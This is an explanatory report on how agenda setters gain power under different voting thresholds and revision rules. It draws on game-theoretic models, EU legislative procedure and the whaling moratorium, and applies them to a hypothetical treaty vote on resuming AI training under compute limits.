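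For example, suppose one state's vote decides whether a limit passes. The state wants a limit of 5 if its own experts trust the new safety methods and 1 if they don't. The eager secretariat doesn't know which is true, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the state wants 5. If the secretariat could make only one offer, it could propose 2, which the state would accept either way, or 10, which the state would accept only if it wants 5. Proposing 10 gives the higher average limit, 3.3.

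Suppose the secretariat can make a second offer, without penalty, if the state refuses the first. After a refusal, the secretariat concludes that the state wants 1 and offers 2. A state that wants 5 expects this, so it will accept a first offer as high as 8, which is three points above its ideal limit, just as 2 is three points below. The secretariat therefore gets 8 one time in three and 2 otherwise, an average of 4. Being able to make a second offer helps the secretariat because that offer serves as a threat.

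The threat works only if the second offer is low enough. If the doubtful state wanted 3, the second offer would be 6, and a state that wanted 5 would refuse anything above 6 in the first round. Coase's argument would then apply, and the secretariat would gain nothing from the right to return.

A higher threshold forces the setter to make a smaller second offer, which can allow a larger first one. Suppose that under a low threshold the decisive state wants either 5 or 2, so the second offer is 4 and the first can be at most 6. If a higher threshold makes that 5 or 1, the second offer falls to 2, but the first can be as high as 8. Evdokimov gives conditions under which the setter gains on balance from the higher threshold, and suggests that US states requiring 60 percent for school budgets may therefore have larger budgets than those requiring 50 percent. Evdokimov did not test this prediction,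 and California's experience with school bonds points the other way.

A cautious setter needs none of this if enough states prefer its favourite limit to the halt, because it can propose that limit.

### If the next proposer is drawn at random

A council could instead draw a proposer at random for each round, as in Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining game (1989). Every state with an ideal limit between 0 and 10 then has a chance to propose. The halt stays in force until a proposal passes. A state's gain from a limit is the number of points by which that limit is closer to its ideal than the halt is, and each round of delay reduces the value of that gain by a fifth.

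Under simple majority rule, the median state's vote is decisive. It would gain 5 points from its favourite limit, which is 5, and nothing from a limit of 10. If a proposal fails, it expects the next one to be worth 3.125 points on average, or 2.5 after allowing for the delay. It therefore accepts any limit between 2.5 and 7.5. States whose ideal limits are in that range propose them, and the others propose the end of the range nearer to their ideal. The average distance from 5 is then 1.875, so the median state gains 3.125 points on average, as it expected.

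At three quarters, a state that wants only 2.5 also has to agree. It would rather wait than accept more than 3.7, while the keener states would rather wait than accept less than 2.7. The range of possible results is much narrower than with a single setter:

| Threshold | One permanent setter | A new proposer drawn each round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 10 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| 75% | 0 to 5 | 2.7 to 3.7 |

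With a random draw, no single body can keep proposals from a vote. A state whose first choice is the halt can still decline to propose on its turn, but another state will then get a turn, so the first state does better to propose 2.5 or 2.7. This sets a minimum for the limit, which changing the threshold could not do when one body held the right to propose.

The proposer also gains less than it would when dividing money, because the same compute limit applies to every state. With a full resumption package, the proposer could vary some terms by state, for example by relaxing inspections for one and bringing forward the date for another.

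The draw need not give every state an equal chance to propose, either. If only states with large data centres could propose, or if they proposed more often, the results would shift towards the limits those states prefer. The figures also depend on the assumption that a limit stays in force once it passes, so no state has to worry that a later proposer will reopen it.

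## When the agenda setter can keep revising the package

An Oregon school board was done once voters passed a budget, but a treaty secretariat could win provisional approval for one package and then keep proposing revisions until training is due to resume. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) showed that a setter with this power can often get the package it likes best, even when the voters see what it is doing.

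Their model has an odd number of voters, one agenda setter who does not vote, and a fixed number of rounds. In each round the setter proposes a package and the council votes between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and only the package that survives the last round takes effect. The setter chooses each proposal after seeing the earlier results and cannot make binding promises about later ones. Each voter looks ahead to the package that would finally take effect if the proposal passes and if it fails, and votes for the one it prefers.

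Legislatures do revise decisions in this way before they take effect. Ali and colleagues give the example of the US tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which Congress had set to expire at the end of 2010. In December 2010, Congress extended them to 2012.

### Four packages and three votes

Ali and colleagues illustrate the model with four policies and three voters. The policies could be these resumption packages:

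| Package | Compute limit | Resident inspectors | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 times the present limit | None | In five years |
| X | 30 times | In the largest data centres | Now |
| Y | 3 times | In every data centre | In two years |
| Halt | No change | None | None |

The secretariat wants as much compute as possible, so it ranks W first, then X, Y and the halt. The voters are three invented states. Farland objects to resident inspectors, Gorvia wants inspections and an early start, and Hesmark fears a large rise in compute before it is ready. They rank the packages as follows:

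| State | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farland | Halt | W | X | Y |
| Gorvia | X | Y | Halt | W |
| Hesmark | Y | Halt | W | X |

A package passes if two of the three states vote for it. Y beats the halt, X beats Y, and W beats X, each by two votes to one. But Y also beats W, the halt beats X, and all three states prefer the halt to W.

If only one round is left and the halt is the default, the secretariat can get Y and nothing better. If Y is the default it can get X, and if X is the default it can get W. Working backwards from there gives the final result for any number of rounds:

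| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| W | W | W | W |

With three rounds, the council ends up with W, the one package that every state likes less than the halt. The secretariat first proposes Y. If Y passes, the remaining two rounds lead to W, and if Y fails, they start from the halt and lead to X. The states are therefore choosing between W and X, and Farland and Hesmark prefer W. Farland votes for Y although it ranks Y last, and Gorvia votes against Y although it prefers Y to the halt. The secretariat then proposes X and finally W, and Farland and Hesmark vote yes each time.

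The secretariat could also propose W straight away. Farland and Hesmark would accept it, because refusing would lead to X. The minutes would not show that all three states would rather have kept the halt.

All the states would gain from a pact to vote down every proposal. But in the last round the secretariat would offer Y, and Gorvia and Hesmark would have a reason to break the pact because both prefer Y to the halt. Ali and colleagues leave open how much disciplined voting blocs could weaken the agenda setter.

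A rule change would be more reliable. If the council had to finish with a vote between the surviving package and the original halt, W and X would both lose that vote, so the secretariat could get only Y, the same result as with a single offer. The final vote has to be against the original halt, because a vote against whatever package passed last would just be another round.

### If the setter has to publish the agenda first

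Earlier work mostly assumed that agenda setters announce all their proposals in advance. If the secretariat announced that it would propose Y, then X, then W, and the states voted for whichever package they preferred at each step, it would get W through one of McKelvey's chains of majority votes. The plan fails if the states look ahead. Once Y has passed, Gorvia and Hesmark see that accepting X would lead to W, which they like less than Y, so they reject X. They then reject W too, and the council keeps Y.

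The secretariat can do better by announcing X first and Y second. If X passes, it then beats Y. If X fails, Y beats the halt. The first vote is therefore a choice between X and Y, and a majority prefers X. No agenda fixed in advance can get the secretariat W.

Shepsle and Weingast worked out the general limit in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), a conference paper they published in 1984. Package A *covers* package B if a majority prefers A to B and every package that beats A also beats B. The halt covers W, because the halt beats W and so does Y, the only package that beats the halt. The halt does not cover X, because Y beats the halt but loses to X. With a fixed agenda and far-sighted voters, the setter can get only packages that the default does not cover. Such a package must beat either the default or another package that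 beats the default.

Ali and colleagues cite McKelvey's 1986 finding that a setter with a fixed agenda can reach only packages near the default, and that the reachable distance from the default shrinks to zero as the voters' ideal points converge. A secretariat that can adapt its proposals escapes this limit, so a treaty that made it publish its whole agenda before the first vote would remove much of its power.

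### When the setter can always find an improvement

Ali and colleagues call a set of packages and preferences *manipulable* if, for every package except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer. The four packages meet this condition because the secretariat and a majority prefer Y to the halt, X to Y, and W to X.

Their main theorem covers a finite list of packages, no two of which anyone ranks equal. If the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of packages, the setter gets its favourite from every starting default if and only if the condition holds. The proof repeats the reasoning in the table. With one round, the setter gets its favourite among the packages that beat the default. With two, it gets its favourite among those that beat the one-round result. Each extra round allows another improvement until none is left.

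A real negotiation might have millions of possible packages, and the theorem would require millions of rounds. Ali and colleagues therefore proved a second version for packages that can vary continuously. For any chosen distance from the setter's favourite, a fixed number of rounds is enough to get within it, however finely the council divides the scale. They give no general figure for that number, which could be large if each improvement is small.

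When the condition fails, the setter's inability to commit to an agenda hurts it. Suppose the states' preferences changed so that X beat both W and the halt, and W beat Y. The secretariat could then not improve on X, because it prefers only W to X, and W would lose to X. If it could bind itself to propose W first and Y second, it would get W, since the states would accept W to avoid Y. Without a binding agenda, everyone knows it would propose X after a refusal, so the states reject W and wait for X.

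### Why three dimensions are enough

The condition almost always holds when packages have at least three dimensions and voters judge them by straight-line distance from their ideal points. Ali and colleagues showed that in three dimensions it holds whenever no four ideal points, counting the setter's, lie in one plane. With more dimensions, the same must be true for any three dimensions taken alone. If the ideal points were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of an exception would be zero. A package of compute, conditions and timing has three dimensions, the minimum for this result.

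The proof involves finding a small change that suits both the setter and a majority. Through any package other than the setter's ideal runs a flat plane at right angles to the line towards that ideal. A small step within this plane leaves the setter almost as well off. If the package is 1 unit from the setter's ideal, a sideways step of 0.01 increases the distance only to 1.00005.

The setter now needs a sideways step that a majority likes. Each state's mark is the point in the plane nearest to its ideal point. A line through the package and one state's mark can pass through at most one other mark, because otherwise the setter and three states would have ideal points in a single plane. In a council of 15, at least 13 marks are therefore off the line, and at least seven of them are on the same side. A small step towards that side, angled slightly towards the first state's mark, pleases those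 seven states and the first one, which makes eight votes.

The setter then adds a small step straight towards its own ideal. A forward step of 0.001 gains it about 20 times what it lost from the sideways step of 0.01. If both steps are small enough, the eight states are still better off.

The three blocs from the earlier example show how this can build up. Suppose a secretariat wants a high limit, strict conditions and an immediate start, so its ideal point is (1, 1, 1). That package is 1.41 from each bloc's ideal point, while the halt is only 1 away, so all three blocs prefer the halt. These are the results under simple majority rule, starting from the halt, if blocs accept a package that is just as good for them as the alternative:

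| Rounds | Final package | Distance from the secretariat's ideal | Distances from the Compute, Safety and Early blocs' ideals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.79, 0.79, 0.58) | 0.52 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.19 |
| 2 | (0.94, 0.68, 0.73) | 0.42 | 1.00, 1.24, 1.19 |
| 3 | (0.81, 0.88, 0.93) | 0.24 | 1.29, 1.24, 1.19 |
| 6 | (0.92, 0.95, 0.98) | 0.10 | 1.36, 1.35, 1.32 |

If the secretariat can make only one offer, it has to leave two blocs at least as well off as under the halt. Three rounds of offers bring it most of the way to its ideal package and leave every bloc worse off than under the halt.

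### One dimension, two dimensions and the extra issue

More rounds do not help the setter when only the compute limit is open. Once the limit is between the median state's ideal and the setter's, the setter cannot move it any closer to its own ideal, because a majority would oppose the change. The eager secretariat in the previous section would get a limit of 10 under simple majority rule whether it could make one offer or a hundred.

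Two dimensions are an intermediate case. The plane in the proof becomes a line, so the only sideways steps are left and right. If one state's ideal point is in line with the package and the setter's ideal point, and the other states split evenly between left and right, neither step has a majority.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, in *Online Appendix to “Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature”*, work through an example with three voters and a setter whose ideal point is outside the triangle formed by theirs. If a package lies outside the triangle on the line between one voter's ideal point and the setter's, the setter cannot win a majority for any revision the setter prefers. A majority would have to include that voter, and any change that voter likes makes the package worse for the setter. These packages form only a thin line, but from many starting points the setter's best revision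 is on that line, and the process then stops.

A setter facing a decision on one or two issues therefore gains by adding issues until there are three, even if the current policy on an added issue is already the one it likes best. Suppose the council is voting only on compute and timing, and the secretariat is happy with the existing inspection rules. The secretariat could still reopen those rules, offer changes to them to win votes on compute and timing, and later restore them.

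The rule that no proposal may change more than one dimension looks better when the agenda setter can keep revising the package. With the three blocs, it would keep the secretariat from moving the council away from the halt at all, but it would also block the equal compromise.

### What a higher threshold does

The geometric argument guarantees only a bare majority, which is eight votes in a council of 15, so it doesn't help a setter who needs ten. The main theorem works for any voting rule, but it requires that for every package except the setter's favourite, there is another that the setter prefers and that can win the required number of votes. This condition is harder to meet when more votes are needed.

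The condition fails whenever there is an unbeaten package other than the setter's favourite. If the council adopts such a package, the setter cannot replace it, however many rounds remain. The voting thresholds that guarantee an unbeaten package therefore matter here too. In a council of 15 voting on three dimensions, for example, that threshold is 12 votes.

In a large council whose members' ideal points have no deep gaps between them, Caplin and Nalebuff's 64 percent rule still limits the setter when voters look ahead. The final package ends a chain in which each package could win the required votes against the one before it, so it must be closer to the mean voter's ideal point than the halt is.

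Unanimity protects the three blocs in the same way. The secretariat can then get (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), which leaves each bloc exactly as well off as under the halt, and extra rounds don't get it anything more. Under a two-thirds rule that two blocs can satisfy, the secretariat gets everything in the table above.

### Side payments bring the power back

This protection disappears if the setter can also move money or other benefits between states. Ali and colleagues define a *distribution problem* by two properties. First, whatever a player lacks either goes to someone else or is wasted. Second, if a player has more than the minimum, taking some of it away can make everyone else better off. In such a problem, the setter can get its favourite package under any rule that gives no voter a veto. Adding money to any other decision turns it into a distribution problem.

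Suppose the restart comes with a fund of $100 million. Under the default, Farland gets $40 million, Gorvia $30 million, Hesmark $20 million and the secretariat's own programmes $10 million. A proposal needs two votes to pass, so the secretariat can take one state's share in each round, first Farland's, then Gorvia's and finally Hesmark's. With three rounds to go, Farland and Gorvia expect to end up with nothing whether or not the first proposal passes, so they have no reason to oppose it, and Hesmark is outvoted.

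Under a higher threshold, the secretariat can strip fewer states at a time. If *q* of *n* votes are required, it can ignore *n* − *q* states in each round, so it needs *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. For a council of 15:

| Votes needed | States the setter can ignore in each round | Rounds that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 | 1 | 15 |
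| 15 | 0 | No number |

As Ali and colleagues point out, the last column is also the Nakamura number for thresholds below unanimity. Once payments are possible, a 12-vote threshold delays the setter by only two rounds compared with simple majority rule. Three rounds are enough for any threshold up to two-thirds, so the common choice between a simple majority and a two-thirds majority makes no difference here.

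The setter ends up paying no state for its vote, because each state gives way for fear of being the one left out. The package may also be wasteful. In another of Ali and colleagues' examples, the setter adopts every available public project, including those that cost more than they are worth, and makes the voters pay for all of them.

In a restart treaty, national shares of a fixed total of training compute would probably come closest to this, since the secretariat could cut one state's share and divide it among the rest. Common terms, such as a single limit and one set of safety tests, would give the secretariat much less room to benefit some states at another's expense.

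The argument depends on how states vote when both results would leave them equally well off. Ali and colleagues assume that a state facing the same two final results always breaks the tie the same way. They also construct an equilibrium without that assumption, in which voters break ties against the early proposals. In the example, Hesmark would then keep its $20 million. Real states might well vote no out of resentment when they have nothing to gain or lose.

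### What the setter and the voters have to know

The setter has to know every state's preferences, and the states have to know one another's. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) state this assumption in their slides on the model, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*. If the secretariat misjudges one state in the first of its three votes and the proposal fails, it has two rounds left, starting from the halt, and can get only X.

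*Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* shows that the two-step limit on fixed agendas need not hold when voters are unsure of one another's preferences. According to the paper, a package that would beat every other may then lose, even if nearly everyone on the committee likes it best.

The setter's strategy works if all voters look ahead and also if none do. Ali and colleagues suspect that a mixture could be different, and the four packages show how. Suppose Farland votes for whichever package it prefers at each step, while Gorvia and Hesmark look ahead and know how Farland votes. Farland will reject Y whenever the alternative is the halt. Gorvia and Hesmark can therefore hold out until the last round, when the secretariat has to offer Y and they accept it. Because one state is short-sighted, the secretariat gets its third choice instead of its first. The laboratory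 committees learned to look ahead only with practice, which suggests that such mixtures are common, at least at first.

The model also has a single setter. Rotating the chair would not necessarily stop one state from controlling the outcome. Ali and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Bernheim, Antonio Rangel and Luis Rayo of pork-barrel spending, in which proposers change and the last one is effectively a dictator. If states knew the order in advance, they would compete for the last turn. Ali and colleagues have not worked out what happens when a committee controls the agenda and must first agree on each proposal.

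The assumption of straight-line distance is less of a worry, because Ali and colleagues report that John Duggan and Zizhen Ma reached a similar result for a much wider class of smooth preferences, although their result requires at least four dimensions.

### Talks without a deadline

An agenda setter's power comes from being able to stop revising the package. When the secretariat proposes Y in the last round, everyone knows it can't revise Y afterwards. If the talks could always continue, nobody would believe that Y was final.

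*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010) studies an agenda setter who can nearly always reopen a decision. In the paper's example, three legislators divide ten dollars, and one of them makes all the proposals. A proposal needs two votes to pass, and the proposer's own vote counts. The default gives the proposer $3, the second legislator $3 and the third $4.

If the proposer could make only one offer, they would keep $7, give the second legislator $3 and give the third nothing. The second legislator would have no reason to object. But if the proposer can make another offer after this one passes, the approved division becomes the new default. The proposer can then take all $10 with the vote of the third legislator, who has nothing to lose. The second legislator anticipates this and rejects any offer that leaves the third with less than $3. The proposer ends up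 with $4 and the others get $3 each.

Self-interested voters therefore defend one another, and the setter would be better off if it could promise never to revise the package. Diermeier and Fong found the same pattern for any finite list of policies and any set of preferences.

Without a deadline, the secretariat in the restart example gets only Y. If X were the default, the secretariat could replace it with W, so the states treat a vote for X as a vote for W. Gorvia and Hesmark prefer Y to W, so once Y is in force, they refuse both X and W. Starting from the halt, they accept Y because they know they can keep it in force.

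Ali and colleagues proved that this ordering holds whenever the list of packages is finite and nobody ranks two of them equal. An extra round never hurts the setter as long as the total number of rounds is fixed, but an unlimited number never gives it more than a single offer would. A setter who expects open-ended talks therefore has a reason to create a deadline, perhaps by declaring a crisis or tying the package to something that already has a date. A fixed term, such as the five years proposed for one AI agreement, could serve the same purpose. When side payments are possible and the threshold is two-thirds or lower, the deadline helps the setter as long as the states learn the date at least three rounds before the end.

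Leaving the talks open is not a complete safeguard. Diermeier and Fong mention that problems of dividing benefits have other equilibria, in which the setter randomises its proposals and eventually gets everything. They argue that these equilibria disappear if the legislature must first agree to put the policy back on the agenda. A treaty could require the same agreement before anyone reopens a package. Anesi and Duggan (2015), in *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players*, later found that equilibria in a related version of the model involve essentially no randomisation, and extended the analysis to other voting rules.

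Predictions also become much less certain if packages can vary continuously on many dimensions. *Existence and Indeterminacy of Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Bargaining Games* (Anesi and Duggan, 2016) showed that many bargaining games of this kind have a continuum of equilibria when the players are patient. There are equilibria close to almost any outcome that meets a simple condition on the players' preferences, so it may be hard to predict from the rules alone where open-ended talks would settle.

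## The European Commission: easier to accept a proposal than to amend it

Unlike Oregon's voters, who could not amend a school budget, the governments of the European Union can amend a proposed law. But they usually need far more votes to change it than to accept it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, drafts the law. Ministers from the 27 member states, meeting as the Council of the EU, can accept the draft by a large majority, but they need a unanimous vote to change it against the Commission's wishes. For most laws, the directly elected European Parliament must also agree.

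### What the treaties say

Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union lets the EU pass legislative acts only on a proposal from the Commission, unless the treaties provide otherwise. The Parliament, the governments and groups of citizens can ask for a proposal, but they normally can't write one themselves. The Commission also chooses which treaty article a proposal rests on, which can determine how many votes the proposal needs.

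The Council passes about 80 percent of EU legislation by *qualified majority*. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, this means at least 55 percent of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against, and it takes at least four states to block a proposal, however large they are.

Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU requires the Council to act unanimously to amend a Commission proposal, except in the last stages of the main legislative procedure and under several articles on the EU's budget. The Commission may alter its proposal at any time until the Council has acted, and in practice commissioners can do so orally during a meeting. A majority of governments that wants a change therefore needs the agreement of either every other government or the Commission.

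In a few areas a law can start without the Commission. Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) lists initiatives from a group of member states, recommendations from the European Central Bank and requests from the Court of Justice. In these cases the Council can accept the Parliament's amendments without unanimity even if the Commission opposes them, but adopting the law takes 72 percent of the states, or 20 of the 27, instead of 55 percent.

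### One proposal and one amendment

Suppose the EU is deciding how much to cut emissions from trucks. One state wants a cut of 1 percent, another wants 2 percent, and so on up to 27 percent. Each state prefers whichever option is nearer to its favourite, and all proposals are in whole percentages. If no proposal is adopted, there is no cut. For simplicity, the example leaves out the Parliament and the population condition, so 15 votes are enough to adopt a proposal.

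The Commission wants the largest cut it can get and proposes 25 percent. A minister moves to replace this with 14 percent, the median state's favourite.

| Vote | For | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend 25 percent to 14 percent | 19 | 8 | 27 | Fails |
| Adopt 25 percent instead of no cut | 15 | 12 | 15 | Passes |

The amendment has more support than the law that passes. If 15 votes had been enough to amend the proposal, the cut would have fallen to 14 percent, and at least 20 states would have preferred that to no cut. The Commission's proposal passes unamended because it needs only 15 states to prefer it, even slightly, to no cut, while its opponents need all 27 to agree on an amendment.

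This power shrinks when governments agree. If all 27 wanted cuts of between 10 and 15 percent, they would all prefer a 15 percent cut to a 25 percent cut and could unanimously amend the proposal. The Commission would do best to propose 15 percent, the largest cut any government wants, because at least one government would oppose any amendment. Under a closed rule it could get 19 percent, since every state would prefer that to no cut.

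*The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* (George Tsebelis, 1994) analyses the same difference between the votes needed to accept and to amend, but with the Parliament as the agenda setter. Under a procedure that the EU has since replaced, the Parliament could suggest changes to a law. If the Commission accepted them, the Council could adopt the result by qualified majority but needed unanimity to modify it. Tsebelis called the Parliament a *conditional* agenda setter because it had this advantage only if the Commission agreed.

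### A way round the Commission

Today the Parliament has a stronger position under the ordinary legislative procedure, formerly called codecision. The Parliament first adopts a position on the Commission's proposal. If the Council agrees, that position becomes law. If not, the Council adopts its own version and sends it back, and the Parliament has three months to respond. If the Parliament approves the Council's version or does not decide in time, that version becomes law. The Parliament can instead reject or amend it by a majority of all its members.

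Any amendments return to the Council, which again needs unanimity to accept those the Commission opposes. If the Council doesn't accept them all, a Conciliation Committee with equal numbers from each side has six weeks to write a joint text. The unanimity rule no longer applies at this stage, so the Council's members on the committee can agree to the joint text by qualified majority, and so can the full Council afterwards, even if the Commission opposes it.

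The 19 states that wanted a 14 percent cut could therefore get it with the Parliament's help. They would adopt the Commission's 25 percent as the Council's position, wait for the Parliament to amend it to 14, and then agree to 14 in conciliation. The plan is risky because 25 percent would become law if the Parliament failed to act in time. It also requires a qualified majority that can trust the Parliament to share its preference.

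Neither the Parliament nor the Council can amend the conciliation committee's joint text. König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) pointed out that this gives the committee some agenda-setting power of its own. The Commission takes part in the committee's meetings but has no vote. Its opinion can still matter, because the Parliament tends to do better in conciliation when the Commission supports it.

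The Commission's best defence against unwanted amendments is to withdraw the proposal before the Council adopts its position. The Court of Justice confirmed this power in 2015, in a dispute over loans to countries outside the EU. The Commission had proposed a general law that would let it grant such loans quickly. The Parliament and the Council planned to require a separate legislative procedure for each loan, so the Commission withdrew the proposal. The Council sued and lost. But the power is not a general veto, because the Commission must explain each withdrawal and the Court can review its reasons.

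A threat to withdraw a proposal works only if the Commission would rather have no law than the amended one. That was plausible for the loans, since the amendment would have defeated the purpose of the law. It is not plausible for the trucks, because a Commission that wants the largest possible cut prefers 14 percent to nothing. The governments could therefore ignore a threat to withdraw the proposal.

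### Who gets what they want

Researchers have tested these ideas by asking people close to the negotiations where each institution stood at the start. They place those positions and the final law on the same scale and measure the distances. If the Commission wanted a cut of 25 percent, the Parliament wanted 20 and the law set 16, the Parliament came closer to getting what it wanted. *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* presents data collected by Arregui, Perarnaud and their predecessors on 363 disputed issues in 141 proposals from 1999 to 2019. *DEU IV* adds 113 issues from the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, based on interviews with 119 experts.

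*The distribution of power among EU institutions* (Costello and Thomson, 2013) used data of this kind on proposals negotiated between 1999 and 2009 to compare codecision with consultation, in which the Parliament gives an opinion but the Council decides. Codecision strengthened the Parliament and weakened the Commission, although the Parliament still did less well than the Council. This fits the treaty rules, since consultation has no conciliation stage where a qualified majority can suffice instead of unanimity.

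Most negotiations now take place in *trilogues*, informal meetings between representatives of the three institutions. Many scholars expected these to weaken the Commission further. If the Parliament and the Council can talk directly, they need the Commission less as a go-between and can more easily agree to rewrite its proposal. Others expected trilogues to strengthen the Commission, because it takes part early, while it can still withdraw the proposal.

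Laloux, in *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, tested this on 1,192 codecision laws from 1999 to 2016. The measure was roughly the chance that a given word of the Commission's proposal changed before the law passed. About 19 percent of the laws were "trivial agreements", on which the institutions had nothing to negotiate. Some earlier research had grouped these with formally negotiated laws, which made formal negotiations appear to change the Commission's proposals less than they did.

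When Laloux grouped the laws in that way, informal deals appeared to change about 12 percentage points more of the wording than agreements at the Council's second reading. When the trivial agreements were counted separately, informal deals changed about 4 points less than second-reading agreements. Only 6 percent of the laws reached a third reading, after conciliation, and their wording changed about 6 points more than that of the second-reading agreements. Losing the Commission's unanimity protection thus seems to have made only a modest difference to the wording, though negotiators who expect to lose in conciliation may give way before it begins.

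Laloux offers two explanations for why the informal talks made so little difference. The Commission may have remained influential throughout, or it may have had so little influence after publishing a proposal that the talks could not reduce it. Counting the words changed does not show which is right. Changing 25 percent to 14 percent alters only one number in the text but most of the law's effect, and a proposal can survive intact because the Commission had already given the governments what they wanted.

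Amie Kreppel and Buket Oztas raise the second possibility in *Leading the Band or Just Playing the Tune?*, which distinguishes political agenda setters from technical ones. A technical agenda setter writes the proposals but has little say over the final law. The European Council, where the heads of national governments meet, asks the Commission for many of its proposals, and the Commission often consults governments and the Parliament before publishing one. *Power or Luck?* (Oztas and Kreppel 2022) compares the Commission's annual work programmes with the other institutions' stated priorities to find out how far the Commission's successes depended on the others wanting the same things.

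The Commission has sources of influence that the voting model leaves out. It spends months or years preparing a proposal and usually knows more about the subject than the ministers do. Bunea and Thomson argue in *Consultations with interest groups and the empowerment of executives* that consulting outside groups increases its influence further. An agenda setter needs this information to judge how far it can push a proposal. In the truck example, a proposal of 26 percent instead of 25 would leave one of the 15 supporters indifferent.

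Kardasheva's *Package Deals In EU Decision Making* examined 1,465 proposals that the EU completed between May 1999 and April 2007, and found that the Parliament also gained influence by delaying proposals and by linking several of them in one deal. Governments that wanted control over spending and a quick decision could get both by giving the Parliament more power elsewhere. The Commission may write each proposal separately, but it can't stop the Parliament and the governments from trading concessions across proposals.

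The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the simple example does. The unanimity rule makes the Commission's proposals harder to rewrite, but the example exaggerates the Commission's advantage because it leaves out Parliament and conciliation. The Commission's own *How decisions are made* states that a final law may differ substantially from the original proposal.

### Two thresholds for a restart vote

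A restart treaty that requires two-thirds of states to adopt a package has settled only half the matter if it doesn't state how many can amend one. The truck example carries over directly. Suppose 27 states are deciding how many steps to raise the compute limit, their favourites run from 1 to 27 steps, and the default is the halt. Only the secretariat may propose, but any state may move an amendment. These are the smallest and largest rises that the secretariat can get without an amendment defeating them, if states vote for what they prefer at each step:

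| Votes needed to amend | Smallest rise | Largest rise if adoption needs 15 votes | Largest rise if adoption needs 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| 27 | 1 | 25 | 15 |

When adoption takes 15 votes, raising the amendment threshold from 15 votes to 27 increases the maximum an eager secretariat can get from 15 steps to 25. Then raising the adoption threshold to 20 brings that maximum back down to 15. A government that asked for "higher thresholds" without saying which might therefore cancel out the protection it wanted.

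The amendment threshold can also set a minimum rise in compute, which the adoption threshold could not do in the Oregon-style vote. A cautious secretariat that proposes a rise of 5 steps can win 25 votes against the halt. But 18 states would prefer 14 steps, and they can amend the proposal to 14 if amendments need only 15 votes. If amendments need unanimity, those states have to accept 5. No amendment threshold helps if the secretariat makes no proposal.

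Making amendments easy to pass can also let opponents defeat a package that would otherwise be adopted. Suppose adoption needs 20 votes, amendments need only 15, and the secretariat proposes 15 steps, which would pass. Seven states would rather keep the halt. They could join the ten keenest states in voting to raise the proposal to 20 steps, and the amendment would pass with 17 votes. The amended package would then fail, because at most 18 states prefer 20 steps to the halt. The keen states could avoid this by anticipating the final vote, but requiring 20 votes for amendments as well would be safer. The seven states could then find at most 19 votes for any amendment that would make the package fail.

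## The whaling moratorium: packages to lift a halt that needs three quarters

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, voted to halt commercial whaling worldwide from the 1985–86 season. Members promised to review the ban by 1990, but changing it takes three quarters of the votes. IWC chairs and governments have since put together four main packages to lift or loosen the moratorium, but it is still in force. This makes it a good case for studying how a high voting threshold affects a restart.

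### A review date but no expiry date

Each IWC member has one vote. Article III of the *1946 Whaling Convention* (1946) lets a simple majority of those voting decide most questions. Changes to the Schedule, the binding annex that sets catch limits and sanctuaries, need three quarters. When packages vary along three dimensions, that is just short of the share that guarantees at least one package no other can beat.

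The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, according to a hearing of the U.S. Congress (1982). That was 78 percent of the votes cast, and it would have failed if two of the abstaining governments had voted no. Opponents of whaling also had to give up the low short-term quotas that a committee had recommended, which members repeatedly overturned in the closing hours of the meeting.

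The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set commercial catch limits at zero for the 1985–86 season "and thereafter". By 1990 the Commission was to assess the effect on whale stocks and consider other limits. If members could not agree on any, the limit stayed at zero. Governments that wanted commercial whaling therefore needed three quarters of the votes, and slightly more than one quarter was enough to block them.

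A member can opt out of a change to the Schedule by objecting within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but Norway did not, so the ban does not bind it. Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with an objection, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). Japan kept whaling under permits for scientific research, which the Convention allows.

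The default was therefore ambiguous. Commercial whaling was banned on paper, but in practice there was a growing hunt that the IWC did not control. A government that opposed whaling could reasonably reject a package as worse than a complete ban or accept it as better than the existing hunt.

### Ireland's bargain

At the 1997 meeting in Monaco, Ireland presented a package that would have banned whaling on the high seas but allowed it within 200 miles of the coast, under inspection. The package would also have limited whale products to local consumption and phased out lethal scientific whaling, according to The Irish Times' *Irish whaling plan opposed as commission meets*. Michael Canny, the Irish commissioner, argued that the existing ban was failing. In The Irish Times' *Whaling commissioner defends hunting proposal*, he pointed out that Japan and Norway had caught 1,043 whales the year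 before.

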